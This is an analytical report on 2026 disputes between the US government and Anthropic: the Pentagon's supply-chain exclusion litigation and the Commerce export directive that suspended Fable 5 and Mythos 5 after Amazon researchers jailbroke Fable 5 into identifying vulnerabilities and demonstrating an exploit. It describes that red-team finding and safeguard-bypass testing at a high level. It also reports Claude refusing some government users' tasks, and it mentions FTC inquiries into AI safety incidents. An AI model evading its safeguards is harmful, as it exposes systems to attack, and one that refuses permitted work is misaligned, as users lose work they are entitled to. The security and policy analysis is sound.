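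At the hearing on 19 May, Judge Gregory Katsas suggested setting aside both the "crazy rhetoric" and the fear that Anthropic could switch Claude off remotely, and said the Pentagon would still be left with an unpredictable model, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Sharon Swingle, for the government, argued that the main problem was trust, because Anthropic might add new red lines later. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box". An argument based on opacity would also apply to rival models, which are opaque too.

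In the majority opinion of 25 September (No. 26-1049), Judge Katsas therefore relied on something more specific to Anthropic, the company's restrictions on Claude. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written "constitution" of principles and to refuse certain tasks, such as helping to make biological weapons. By his account, these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. A recent dispute over whether Anthropic's contract allowed the use of Claude in an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would perform as needed. The D.C. Circuit concluded that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a risk.

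Judge Lin's point that Anthropic can't alter a model once the Pentagon has installed it doesn't refute this argument. A model that never changes can still refuse a task because of how its developer trained it. The incidents are weaker evidence. The one the government stressed in California involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with officials to fix the problem. In the case of the overseas operation, an unnamed Anthropic executive had made a comment to a software vendor, but nobody had tried to stop the use, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the exclusion that Anthropic had no objection.

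Judge Katsas still had to show that the statute covered these restrictions. FASCSA covers the risk that any person may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it so as to "deny" its function. Anthropic argued that these words imply ill intent. The majority instead gave them broad dictionary meanings, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). To manipulate is to arrange or control something skilfully, and to deny is to decline to allow it. On this reading, the test is what Anthropic does, regardless of its motive. The majority also gave the Pentagon extra deference because the case involved national security. CCIA is a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, but it cites the pages of the opinion for each step.

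Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on this question of interpretation. Using the same methods as the majority and the history of the law, she concluded that Congress was targeting "nefarious actors" who subvert systems by deception. She warned that under the majority's definition, a supplier willing and able to enforce limits the Pentagon finds unreasonable is certain to "manipulate" the product, not merely at risk of doing so.

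Suppose a company sells mapping software with a licence for 500 users, and the program locks out the 501st. The company has skilfully controlled the product and declined to allow a function, so the majority's definitions seem to cover it. The Pentagon would still have to find that excluding the company was necessary for national security and that nothing milder would work, so in practice those findings would have to be the main limit on the law. The majority's reading has a practical logic, since soldiers who can't use a tool in battle are no better off if its maker disclosed the restriction. But disclosure helps earlier, when the Pentagon can read the terms and buy something else, whereas a saboteur gives it no chance to do so.

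The majority also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims. It held that the Pentagon had notified the company promptly and then given it a fair opportunity to contest the exclusion. On free speech, it held that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company supported more regulation of AI.

### Where the rulings conflict

Both rulings can remain in force because the courts reviewed different measures. Judge Lin struck down Trump's order to all agencies, Hegseth's ban on contractors' commercial dealings, and the Section 3252 designation. The D.C. Circuit considered only the FASCSA exclusion, which covers the Pentagon's own systems and contractors' work for it. Judges can also hold, without contradiction, that a company that openly refuses a contract clause is not an "adversary" committing sabotage under Section 3252 but is a "person" who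 manipulates a product under FASCSA. Anthropic may therefore sell to civilian agencies, and defence contractors may use Claude for business unrelated to the Pentagon, but the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own work.

The courts disagree about why Hegseth acted, and they probably can't both be right. He made both designations on the same day, largely for the reasons in Michael's memorandum, so it is hard to believe that he meant one as punishment for speech and the other as an ordinary response to a refused contract term.

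Some of the disagreement may come from how each court framed the question. Judge Lin required the government to prove that it would have acted anyway, so any doubt about motive counted against it. The D.C. Circuit majority stressed deference to the Pentagon on national security, so some doubts counted in the government's favor. The judges also focused on different speech. Judge Katsas contrasted the term Anthropic refused with its support for AI regulation, which it had voiced for years without losing its contracts. Judge Lin was more concerned with Anthropic's public criticism of the Pentagon during the negotiations. Officials could have tolerated the company's support for regulation and still punished it for that criticism.

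The record suggests that both the refusal and the criticism mattered, but for different parts of the government's response. Hegseth made his threat on 24 February, two days before Amodei's public statement, and the condition he set was about the contract. If Anthropic had accepted, he would probably not have designated it. But he went much further than ending the contracts, even though Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon change suppliers, and anger at the company's public stance explains that better than the refusal does. The press had been covering the dispute for weeks by the time of the meeting, so publicity may have contributed even to the threat.

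The motive cannot be known for certain, because Anthropic refused the clause and made public criticisms at the same time. The best test would be a company that rejected the same clause without commenting publicly, but the record contains none. Trump, Hegseth and Michael also each played a part, and they may not have shared a motive. Michael may have cared mostly about operational control, and his emails were courteous throughout, while Trump's post was almost entirely about politics and defiance.

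The rulings are also hard to reconcile on procedure. FASCSA allows an agency to act first and hear the supplier later if the need is urgent, while Section 3252 has no such clause. But Judge Lin found no urgency that could excuse the lack of notice under the Constitution, which applies to both laws. Anthropic had pointed out in its emergency motion, summarised with the D.C. Circuit docket, that the Pentagon immediately barred other contractors from using Claude but required Anthropic to keep supplying it for up to six months. An agency might reasonably want to withdraw a product gradually to avoid disrupting operations, but if it can wait six months, it usually has a few weeks to hear from the supplier first.

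### After the September ruling

In September, the month of the 180-day deadline, the Pentagon said it had stopped using Anthropic's products and removed them from the Maven Smart System, a military data-analysis platform built by Palantir. Even if Anthropic eventually wins, it will regain only the chance to compete for Pentagon work, because no court has ordered the Pentagon to use Claude.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. Its lawyers argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to extracts in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). They also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required, and that the decision conflicts with earlier precedent and with Judge Lin's ruling. The Pentagon declined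 to comment on the pending case.

The request was still undecided on 20 November. Morse based his prediction of a rehearing on three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings in the executive's favour. Three cases are a small sample. Even if the full court reheard the case, it could adopt Judge Henderson's reading of FASCSA and set the exclusion aside without deciding whether Hegseth had punished Anthropic for its speech.

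### Evidence about the rest of the industry

Judge Lin inferred that the government meant to deter others, presumably other AI companies and defence contractors. Neither court had to decide whether any company changed its behaviour.

Her finding of a chilling effect also doesn't necessarily mean that anyone stopped speaking, because the legal test is whether a measure would discourage a person "of ordinary firmness" from doing so. The government did not contest the point, so its lawyers had no reason to test Anthropic's evidence or offer their own.

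The outside briefs describe real concerns but come from a self-selected group. In the D.C. Circuit, 15 sets of outsiders filed briefs for Anthropic, including trade associations and employees of its rivals, and only Thayer filed one for the Pentagon. The briefs leave out anyone who was silenced. A company that quietly accepted the "any lawful use" term, or dropped a planned restriction to avoid trouble, would have had little reason to tell a judge.

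The financial evidence has a similar weakness. Anthropic's loss estimates were forecasts made for litigation, and the injunction stopped most of the measures after less than four weeks. The government cited Anthropic's growth later in the spring as a sign that it had suffered little harm, but Judge Lin gave the figures little weight because her order was already protecting the company. For the same reason, that growth can't show what the full set of measures would have done to Anthropic or to a smaller developer.

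## Official letters and technical tests: the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Pentagon had to disclose much of its internal reasoning in court, but much less is public about why the Commerce Department acted against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. The evidence is mainly three letters from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, remarks by officials (many of them unnamed), and tests that Anthropic ran on its own models and its competitors'. Other developers had to rely on the same evidence to work out what had caused the shutdown and how to avoid one themselves.

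### From release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Fable 5, the public version, relied partly on classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests and answers that look harmful. It redirected risky questions about hacking, biology and chemistry to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its cyber defence programme.

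Some officials were already uneasy about who could use the earlier Mythos model. Herrera and Nolan (2026) recount in *The week that changed AI* that the administration had approved 111 organisations for access, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration reportedly suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said the developer quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. Before Fable 5 came out, the National Security Agency was reportedly already pressing for emergency export controls.

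Researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak in Fable 5 and told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos, and he did that day. Axios reported that Amazon shared its findings with officials that night, and that at least five other companies called the administration on Thursday evening and Friday morning.

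Officials spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, one of them told Axios. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic left them running, and Lutnick's letter arrived late that afternoon.

Anthropic's technical staff travelled to Washington that weekend. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that the talks had "yielded significant progress" and allowed a list of organisations to use Mythos 5 without a licence (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place until 30 June, when he lifted the licence requirement for both models. Baran reports in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) that Lutnick cited Anthropic's promises to cooperate on security and reserved the right to bring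 the controls back if the company broke those promises or circumstances changed.

### How an export order cut off everyone

In the directive of 12 June, Lutnick required Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting either model to any country or to any "foreign person" anywhere, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement expressly covered deemed exports, so it also applied to foreign nationals inside the United States. Americans inside the country could still use both models.

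Suppose a Canadian engineer on a temporary visa works in Seattle beside an American colleague. If the engineer asks Fable 5 a question, the exchange counts as an export to Canada under the directive and requires a licence, but the colleague can ask the same question without one. Anthropic could have blocked users outside the United States by location, but it had no reliable way to tell these two apart. Because a mistake could bring criminal penalties, it switched the models off for both of them.

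Commerce officials can hardly have been surprised, since a few hours earlier the government had asked Anthropic to withdraw the models altogether. But the rule also covered foreign nationals on Anthropic's staff. Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that export controls on a model could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix it.

In legal form, the directive was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a particular company that it needs a licence for something it could previously export freely. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation usually involves. Commerce had earlier used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Lutnick cited two powers:

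- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1)) allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- A Commerce regulation (15 C.F.R. § 744.22(b)) allows a licence requirement where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

Lawyers doubted that either power covered ordinary use of a chatbot. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that in 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department's export bureau advised companies that remote use of cloud software isn't an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. Someone using Fable 5 receives answers, not the model's weights, the numbers that would let them run a copy. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January to bring remote access under export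 controls, which suggests that legislators thought the department lacked that power.

The government could argue that access amounts to a transfer of technology because a competitor can train its own model on enough of Fable 5's answers, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers this argument but points out that the export rules don't treat giving a foreign national the machine-readable form of a program as a deemed export, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein suggested another argument, that the answers themselves count as controlled technology if they contain information necessary for, say, cyberattack software. He thought the legal framework at least "facially plausible", unlike the Pentagon's designation.

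Mayer Brown's lawyers also accepted that Commerce had a factual basis for its concern about foreign military intelligence, given the hacking abilities others had reported in these models. But they found no precedent for requiring a licence for every foreign person on that basis. A hospital in Lyon, for example, would need a licence because of what an intelligence service in Moscow might do. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which left much less in dispute.

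### Two accounts of the same Friday

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar who now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, gave the administration's side on 13 June. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reproduces the opening of his post, in which he said the account was what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government. The table compares his account and unnamed officials' remarks to Axios with Anthropic's public statements and what a source at the company told Axios.

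| | The administration | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What Amazon found | A way past the safeguards that separate Fable 5 from the full hacking abilities of Mythos | A narrow jailbreak that revealed a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities |
| What happened on Friday | Officials asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and he refused | Officials gave the company 90 minutes to withdraw both models and did not explain the threat |
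| Why other developers were unaffected | Their models fall below the level of capability that Mythos set | Their models can do the same things, so the difference in treatment makes no sense |
| What should follow | Anthropic fixes the jailbreak and the government lifts the controls | The government restores access and creates a fair legal process for blocking unsafe models |

Both sides agree that Anthropic kept the models online after officials asked it to act, but they disagree about whether that was reasonable. If Anthropic's source is right about the deadline, the company could hardly have fixed the flaw that afternoon, since the eventual fix required training a new classifier. But Amazon had already told Anthropic about the jailbreak. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic could have avoided the order by starting on a fix or pausing access instead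 of dismissing the report as isolated. Neither side has specified when Amazon first contacted Anthropic, so it is unclear how much time the company had.

Anthropic complained that the letter lacked details, but Lutnick did name a risk: that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report on the letter carried by the Miami Herald. He didn't explain what facts led him to that conclusion. Anthropic acknowledged that officials had described a jailbreak orally and that it had reviewed a report it believed was behind the directive. So the company had a fair idea of the problem by Friday evening, but it had to infer what the government wanted it to disprove.

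The administration was inconsistent about what would end the restriction. Sacks said fixing the jailbreak would be enough. An official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national-security systems, which Anthropic couldn't do for it. Tom's Hardware also relays a report by the news site Semafor that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials hadn't raised this when discussing the jailbreak.

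Worry about foreign access, unlike the jailbreak, explains why Lutnick restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic had lifted some safeguards for Mythos 5's vetted users, so they needed a jailbreak much less. Mythos 5 also came back before Fable 5, and only for approved US organisations. That order makes sense if officials cared a good deal about who was using the models, but it would be odd if weak safeguards were the whole problem.

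In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export bureau, told a House committee that the directive "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. S&P Global (2026) reported that he attributed such assessments to CAISI, the department's testing centre for frontier models. He confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the directive and said the law didn't require them to. His testimony counts against the idea that officials just took Amazon's word, but he gave no results from the evaluation, so nobody outside government could check it.

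Sacks denied that the directive was connected to the Pentagon dispute. Hegseth made that denial harder to believe by celebrating the directive as proof that he had been right to exclude Anthropic. But the order came from Lutnick, and Hegseth's satisfaction is poor evidence of Lutnick's motive. Nothing public about the June directive resembles the memorandum in which the Pentagon complained about Anthropic's conduct in the press.

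### Amazon's interests and the government's advance knowledge

Amazon, one of the first Glasswing partners, had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, supplied much of its computing power and sold access to its models. Amazon would be unlikely to exaggerate a flaw to get Fable 5 banned, because it would lose money too. But it had reason to be cautious, since an attack using a model on its cloud service could damage its reputation. Herrera and Nolan found it unclear whether Jassy expected export controls to follow.

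According to their sources, Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking capabilities of all frontier models, so his warning was broader than the government's response. Axios did not name the other companies that called officials. If any were Anthropic's competitors, their warnings deserve more suspicion than Amazon's, because those companies could expect to gain customers from a shutdown.

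Officials had also known that Fable 5 was coming. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government several times and heard no objection. Another person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release. Both statements come from Anthropic's side, and the second is a much stronger claim. An administration official said the government had tried to get Anthropic to pause the release, but it isn't clear whether he meant before 9 June or during the arguments on 12 June.

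The later order could still be reasonable even after full approval. Drug regulators sometimes withdraw an approved medicine when new evidence shows it is more dangerous than they thought. But Anthropic had said at the launch that people would probably find some jailbreaks, so to justify the order, officials needed to learn something worse from Amazon's report than that a jailbreak existed.

### What Anthropic's tests found

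According to Anthropic, Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic tested whether other models could do the same and published the results on 30 June.

| Task from Amazon's report | Models that Anthropic said could do it |
|---|---|
| Identify the same vulnerabilities | Many weaker models, of which it named three: Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 |
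| Produce the same demonstration of the single exploit | All eight models it tested: Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 |

OpenAI makes the GPT models and the Chinese company Moonshot AI makes Kimi, so a US export order to Anthropic could not keep Kimi from foreign users. Haiku is one of Anthropic's small, cheap models, which suggests that the exploit demonstration was not difficult.

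The best outside support comes from Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. Anthropic gave her Amazon's paper, and in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* she described it as routine defensive work that any capable model can do. In the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026), she said the researchers had used vulnerabilities that were already public and others they had planted themselves, and that their paper discussed no new flaws in real code. She knows the subject well, but Anthropic chose her to read the paper, and she had spent years arguing that broad export controls hurt people who defend computer systems.

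More than 80 other cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. According to Moussouris, they hadn't yet read the paper. Their letter is good evidence that defenders wanted the models back, but it is little evidence of how serious the jailbreak was.

Anthropic also reported that CAISI's researchers had tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the changes and agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". If accurate, this is striking because Kessler later named CAISI as the place where the government makes its own assessments. But the public has only Anthropic's account of the finding, not the test results. Safeguards that are extraordinarily strong by the industry's standards can also be too weak for an unusually dangerous model.

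### Does it follow that the order was unjustified?

Anthropic's argument from comparable models can be written in three steps:

1. Other public models can do what Fable 5 did in Amazon's report.
2. Therefore the jailbreak gave attackers nothing that they couldn't already get elsewhere.
3. Therefore the government had no good reason to restrict Fable 5 and leave the others alone.

The claim that other models could do the same tasks is fairly well supported. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result, but Moussouris independently thought the tasks were ordinary, and the official who explained the different treatment to Axios didn't dispute this claim. It is less clear how easily the other models could do them, because Anthropic said that each model "could" produce the demonstration but didn't publish success rates. If Fable 5 succeeded on its first attempt and Haiku on one attempt in fifty,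 both could do the task, but Fable 5 would save an attacker a lot of time.

Models that get equal results aren't necessarily equally dangerous. Amazon's tasks seem to have been easy enough for small models, so they couldn't show what a stronger model might do on harder ones. In the same way, a schoolchild and a mathematics professor may both score 100% on a simple arithmetic test. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model and nearly all human experts. Fable 5 is the same model with stronger safeguards.

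The danger therefore depends on how often the safeguards fail and how much harm the model can do when they fail. Suppose attackers get past Fable 5's safeguards in 1 attempt in 100 and can then do 100 units of damage, while they get past a weaker rival's safeguards in 1 attempt in 10 but can then do only 5 units. The expected damage per attempt is 1 unit for Fable 5 and 0.5 for the rival. Fable 5 is twice as dangerous in this example, although its safeguards fail a tenth as often. If they failed only once in 1,000 attempts, Fable 5 would be safer than the rival.

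Anthropic replies that this jailbreak never came close to the dangerous abilities. It sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that a user who gets slightly past them still can't reach anything seriously harmful. It calls these requests a safety margin and says that Amazon's method entered the margin but went no further. Trying the same method on tasks that only Mythos 5 can perform would test this directly. Anthropic's post gives no result from such a test, and Kessler didn't describe one either, so the claim that the jailbreak added no danger is plausible but unproven.

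The comparison tests also aren't enough to show that the government had no good reason for the restriction. Officials had less than a day to assess a possible flaw in a model whose maker had warned for months about its hacking skills. A short pause for testing could have been sensible even if the flaw later turned out to be minor. But the restriction lasted more than two weeks, and nationality was a strange basis for it if the jailbreak was the danger, since an American criminal could have used the jailbreak just as well as a foreign one. The eventual shutdown stopped both only because Anthropic couldn't distinguish American users from foreign ones.

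A better defence of the order is that Mythos-class models are more capable than anything else on the market, which officials told Axios was why they didn't regard other models as threats. By that reasoning, GPT-5.5 wasn't comparable, however well it did on Amazon's tasks. But this doesn't explain the timing, because Fable 5 was just as capable on 9 June, when by Anthropic's account the government let the release go ahead. The reason for acting three days later had to come from Amazon's report, and the comparison tests suggest that the report was weak evidence of any new danger.

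On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress asked Lutnick whether the capability was unique to one model and whether the department had evaluated all models against the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also asked for the results. The department could have answered the charge of selective treatment by publishing a comparison of the models, or by showing it to Congress in private if the details were too sensitive.

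### Would the same standard have stopped every release?

Anthropic claimed that applying the government's standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Lutnick's letter set out no technical standard, and whether Anthropic is right depends on which standard he was using.

Anthropic is right if any successful jailbreak is enough to take a model off the market. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the British government, wrote in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had found vulnerabilities in the safeguards of every system it examined. But it also found that, for some kinds of malicious request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one of two models released six months apart as the other. A regulator that demanded perfect safeguards would therefore have no models to approve, but it could set a minimum level of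 effort that some models would meet and others would not.

A rule covering only Mythos-level models would have stopped far fewer releases in June, perhaps only Anthropic's. It would apply to other developers as their models improved. An administration official told Axios that any model at or above that level would have to go through the government. OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 Sol is consistent with such a rule.

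According to press reports that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials initially demanded safeguards that nobody could bypass. Commerce eventually accepted a standard that was much easier to meet. Anthropic supplied a new classifier that, by the company's own measure, blocks the method in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, and it promised closer cooperation. Other developers could probably do something similar, but they would still risk another interruption each time somebody found a new jailbreak.

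The fix also made Fable 5 less useful. Anthropic said the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Flagged requests go to Opus 4.8, a weaker model, which answers them instead. Before the shutdown, more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no such hand-over, according to the launch announcement quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. Anthropic didn't say how far that share fell.

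Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour in Amazon's report, and that trying would make the model worse for defence. By Anthropic's figures, she was wrong about the fix but right that it would make the model worse for defence. Security staff are especially likely to notice the change, because finding and repairing flaws in code can look very much like preparing an attack. An industry-wide rule would affect every developer's customers in this way. But only Anthropic had to add this classifier, so a user whose request Fable 5 blocks can take it to a rival model, which Anthropic's own tests suggest will often be able to help.

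Other developers could learn from these events that the government might act within a day, but not how strong their safeguards needed to be. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the officially voluntary process in the president's executive order of 2 June. A company that takes his warning seriously has a clear reason to show its models to officials before release, whether or not it thinks Fable 5 was dangerous.

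## Earlier and parallel cases in other countries and industries

Governments had been taking chatbots off the market for three years before Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. Most of those restrictions ended within weeks, after the company made changes that the regulator accepted. Companies outside AI have challenged US government blacklistings and presidential orders in court, and some won. None of these companies was in quite the same position as Anthropic, but their choices give some idea of when a company will comply with a government's demands rather than contest them.

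### Chatbots under restriction

The table compares five measures against AI developers. The sixth column counts the days from the start of the restriction to the service's return.

| Case | Legal basis | Stated reason | Notice | Similar services | Time until lifted | What the company changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | EU data-protection law | Use of personal data in training, false statements about people, no age check | None, but 20 days to reply afterwards | Stayed available | 29 days | Privacy information, a way to opt out of training, age checks |
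| DeepSeek in Italy, 2025 | EU data-protection law | Inadequate answers about its handling of data | Two days after a request for information | Stayed available | No end date set | Denied that EU law applied to it |
| DeepSeek in South Korea, 2025 | Korean data-protection law | Data flows and privacy policy that broke Korean rules | About a week after the regulator announced an inquiry | Stayed available | 72 days | Korean privacy policy, age checks, a way to refuse some data transfers |
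| Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia, 2026 | Rules on online content | Sexualised fake images of real people | Malaysia had already asked for stronger safeguards | Stayed available | 22 days in Indonesia, 12 in Malaysia | Extra safeguards, promised in writing to Indonesia |
| OpenAI and Anthropic in the US, 2026 | Consumer-protection law | Possible harm to consumers from safety incidents | Two weeks after the agency confirmed its inquiry | Other developers also under investigation | No product withdrawn | Nothing announced by mid-October |

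OpenAI complied with Italy's order against ChatGPT within a month and won in court three years later. On 20 March 2023, a fault let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later, the president of Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, signed an emergency order to stop OpenAI processing Italians' data, and the rest of the authority ratified it on 8 April, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). OpenAI blocked Italian users and said it was willing to cooperate, the European Audiovisual Observatory reported. The block was so sudden that economists later used it as a natural experiment.

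Some of the Garante's reasons applied to any chatbot. The authority recalled in its *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024) that ChatGPT had given out false information about people and had no filter to keep out children under 13. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on an OpenAI model, also produced false information, but Italians could still use it. The leak involved only ChatGPT, so how selective the order looks depends on which reason mattered most.

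By mid-April 2023, the Garante had given OpenAI a list of changes and promised to suspend its order if the company made them by 30 April, according to Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023). ChatGPT returned on 28 April. In June 2026, Anthropic received no such list, at least in public, and officials gave conflicting accounts of what would end its restriction.

The Garante kept investigating and fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024. A Rome court suspended the fine in March 2025, as Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) recounts, and annulled it a year later. The judge held that Italy had no authority to judge the company, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026), but she didn't clear OpenAI of the violations. A company's quick return to the market is therefore poor evidence that the regulator was acting within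 its powers. OpenAI had good commercial reasons to make the changes in April 2023 whatever it thought of the Garante's jurisdiction, and it could still contest the fine later.

Regulators in Italy and South Korea acted against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek within about two weeks of each other, and the company responded in opposite ways. It told Italy's regulator, the Garante, that it didn't operate there and that European law didn't apply to it. The Garante issued its order on 30 January 2025. In South Korea, DeepSeek appointed a local representative and suspended its app on the recommendation of the Personal Information Protection Commission, as Apostol reported in *DeepSeek Apps Suspended in South Korea*. The commission's chair said in March that DeepSeek considered the Korean market important and would try to comply, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek intends to comply with domestic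 laws* (2025).

The Korean measure was also mild. It stopped only new downloads and left the website open, according to ThaiCERT's *South Korea Temporarily Suspends DeepSeek App Downloads Over Data Protection Concerns* (2025). Existing users could keep the app, though the commission advised them not to enter personal information. The suspension lasted more than twice as long as Italy's block of ChatGPT, perhaps because a company that keeps its current users has less reason to hurry.

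In April the commission told DeepSeek to find a legal basis for sending data abroad, delete the prompts it had already transferred, and publish a privacy policy in Korean (Korea JoongAng Daily, *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information*, 2025). DeepSeek put the app back four days later after meeting only some of these demands. The commission said the company was free to do so (The Sun Malaysia, *DeepSeek available to download again in South Korea after suspension*). Users could now refuse to let DeepSeek pass their data to certain companies in China and the United States, but DeepSeek remained a Chinese company. A regulator worried about privacy rules could accept that outcome, but a government worried about ownership, as Australia was when it barred DeepSeek from official devices, would have gained very little from it.

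Indonesia and Malaysia were the first countries to block Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, according to Ng and Tarigan (2026), in *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds*. Malaysia lifted its block on 23 January 2026, after X, the social network that hosts Grok, confirmed it had added safeguards. Indonesia followed around 1 February. It called the return conditional and threatened to suspend Grok again if X broke its promises, according to RTHK's *Indonesia to restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot* (2026). Lutnick later reserved a similar right to restore controls on Fable 5. The European Union opened an investigation over the same kind of sexual deepfakes but left Grok running, so even governments that agreed about the harm did not all choose to block it.

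The US Federal Trade Commission investigated two competitors, Anthropic and OpenAI, together. It opened its inquiry in the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), and sent demands to both companies on 14 October. Each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, and the agency planned to make senior executives testify, according to an Axios source cited in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). OpenAI promised to "engage constructively", according to Stanciuc's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (2026). An inquiry like this can take years, because an agency is under less pressure to finish when it hasn't taken a product off the market.

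### Xiaomi's victory over the Pentagon

On 14 January 2021, six days before the end of Trump's first term, the Pentagon listed the Chinese smartphone maker Xiaomi as a "Communist Chinese military company", which would have barred Americans from investing in it. Xiaomi sued two weeks later, and on 12 March Judge Rudolph Contreras, of the federal district court in Washington, temporarily blocked the measure.

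The Pentagon had relied mainly on Xiaomi's investment in 5G and AI and on a Chinese government award that its founder, Lei Jun, had received for his contribution to the country's development. Judge Contreras pointed out that 5G and AI were becoming standard in consumer electronics and that hundreds of other entrepreneurs had won the same award. He concluded that the Pentagon lacked substantial evidence for the listing. In May the Pentagon agreed to drop it without Xiaomi having to change anything about its business, and the court formally set it aside on 25 May, 131 days after the listing was made.

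The evidence against Xiaomi would have applied to many companies, whereas the D.C. Circuit relied on the restrictions Anthropic placed on Claude, which were specific to Anthropic. So a company that the government singles out has a good chance in court if officials rely on facts that also apply to firms they left alone, and a worse chance if they can point to something only that company did.

The timing may also have helped Xiaomi. The Biden administration had inherited the listing, and dropping a predecessor's decision is much less embarrassing than dropping one's own. By contrast, Hegseth and Trump were still in office when the courts ruled on Anthropic.

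### The law firms that sued and the ones that settled

In March and April 2025 Trump signed executive orders against five large American law firms that had worked with people he regarded as enemies. The orders threatened the firms' security clearances, their access to federal buildings and their clients' government contracts. The threat to clients' contracts resembles Hegseth's announcement about Anthropic, since both put pressure on a company through its customers.

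Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey sued over Trump's orders against them. In each case a judge temporarily blocked much of the order within a week, and a later ruling struck it down as unconstitutional. Paul Weiss instead made a deal with Trump within a week, and he withdrew the order against it. Eight other firms that had not received orders then settled too. The nine firms that made deals pledged a total of $940 million in free legal work, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Rattles Top Law Firms Before Bowing Out of Court Fight* (2026).

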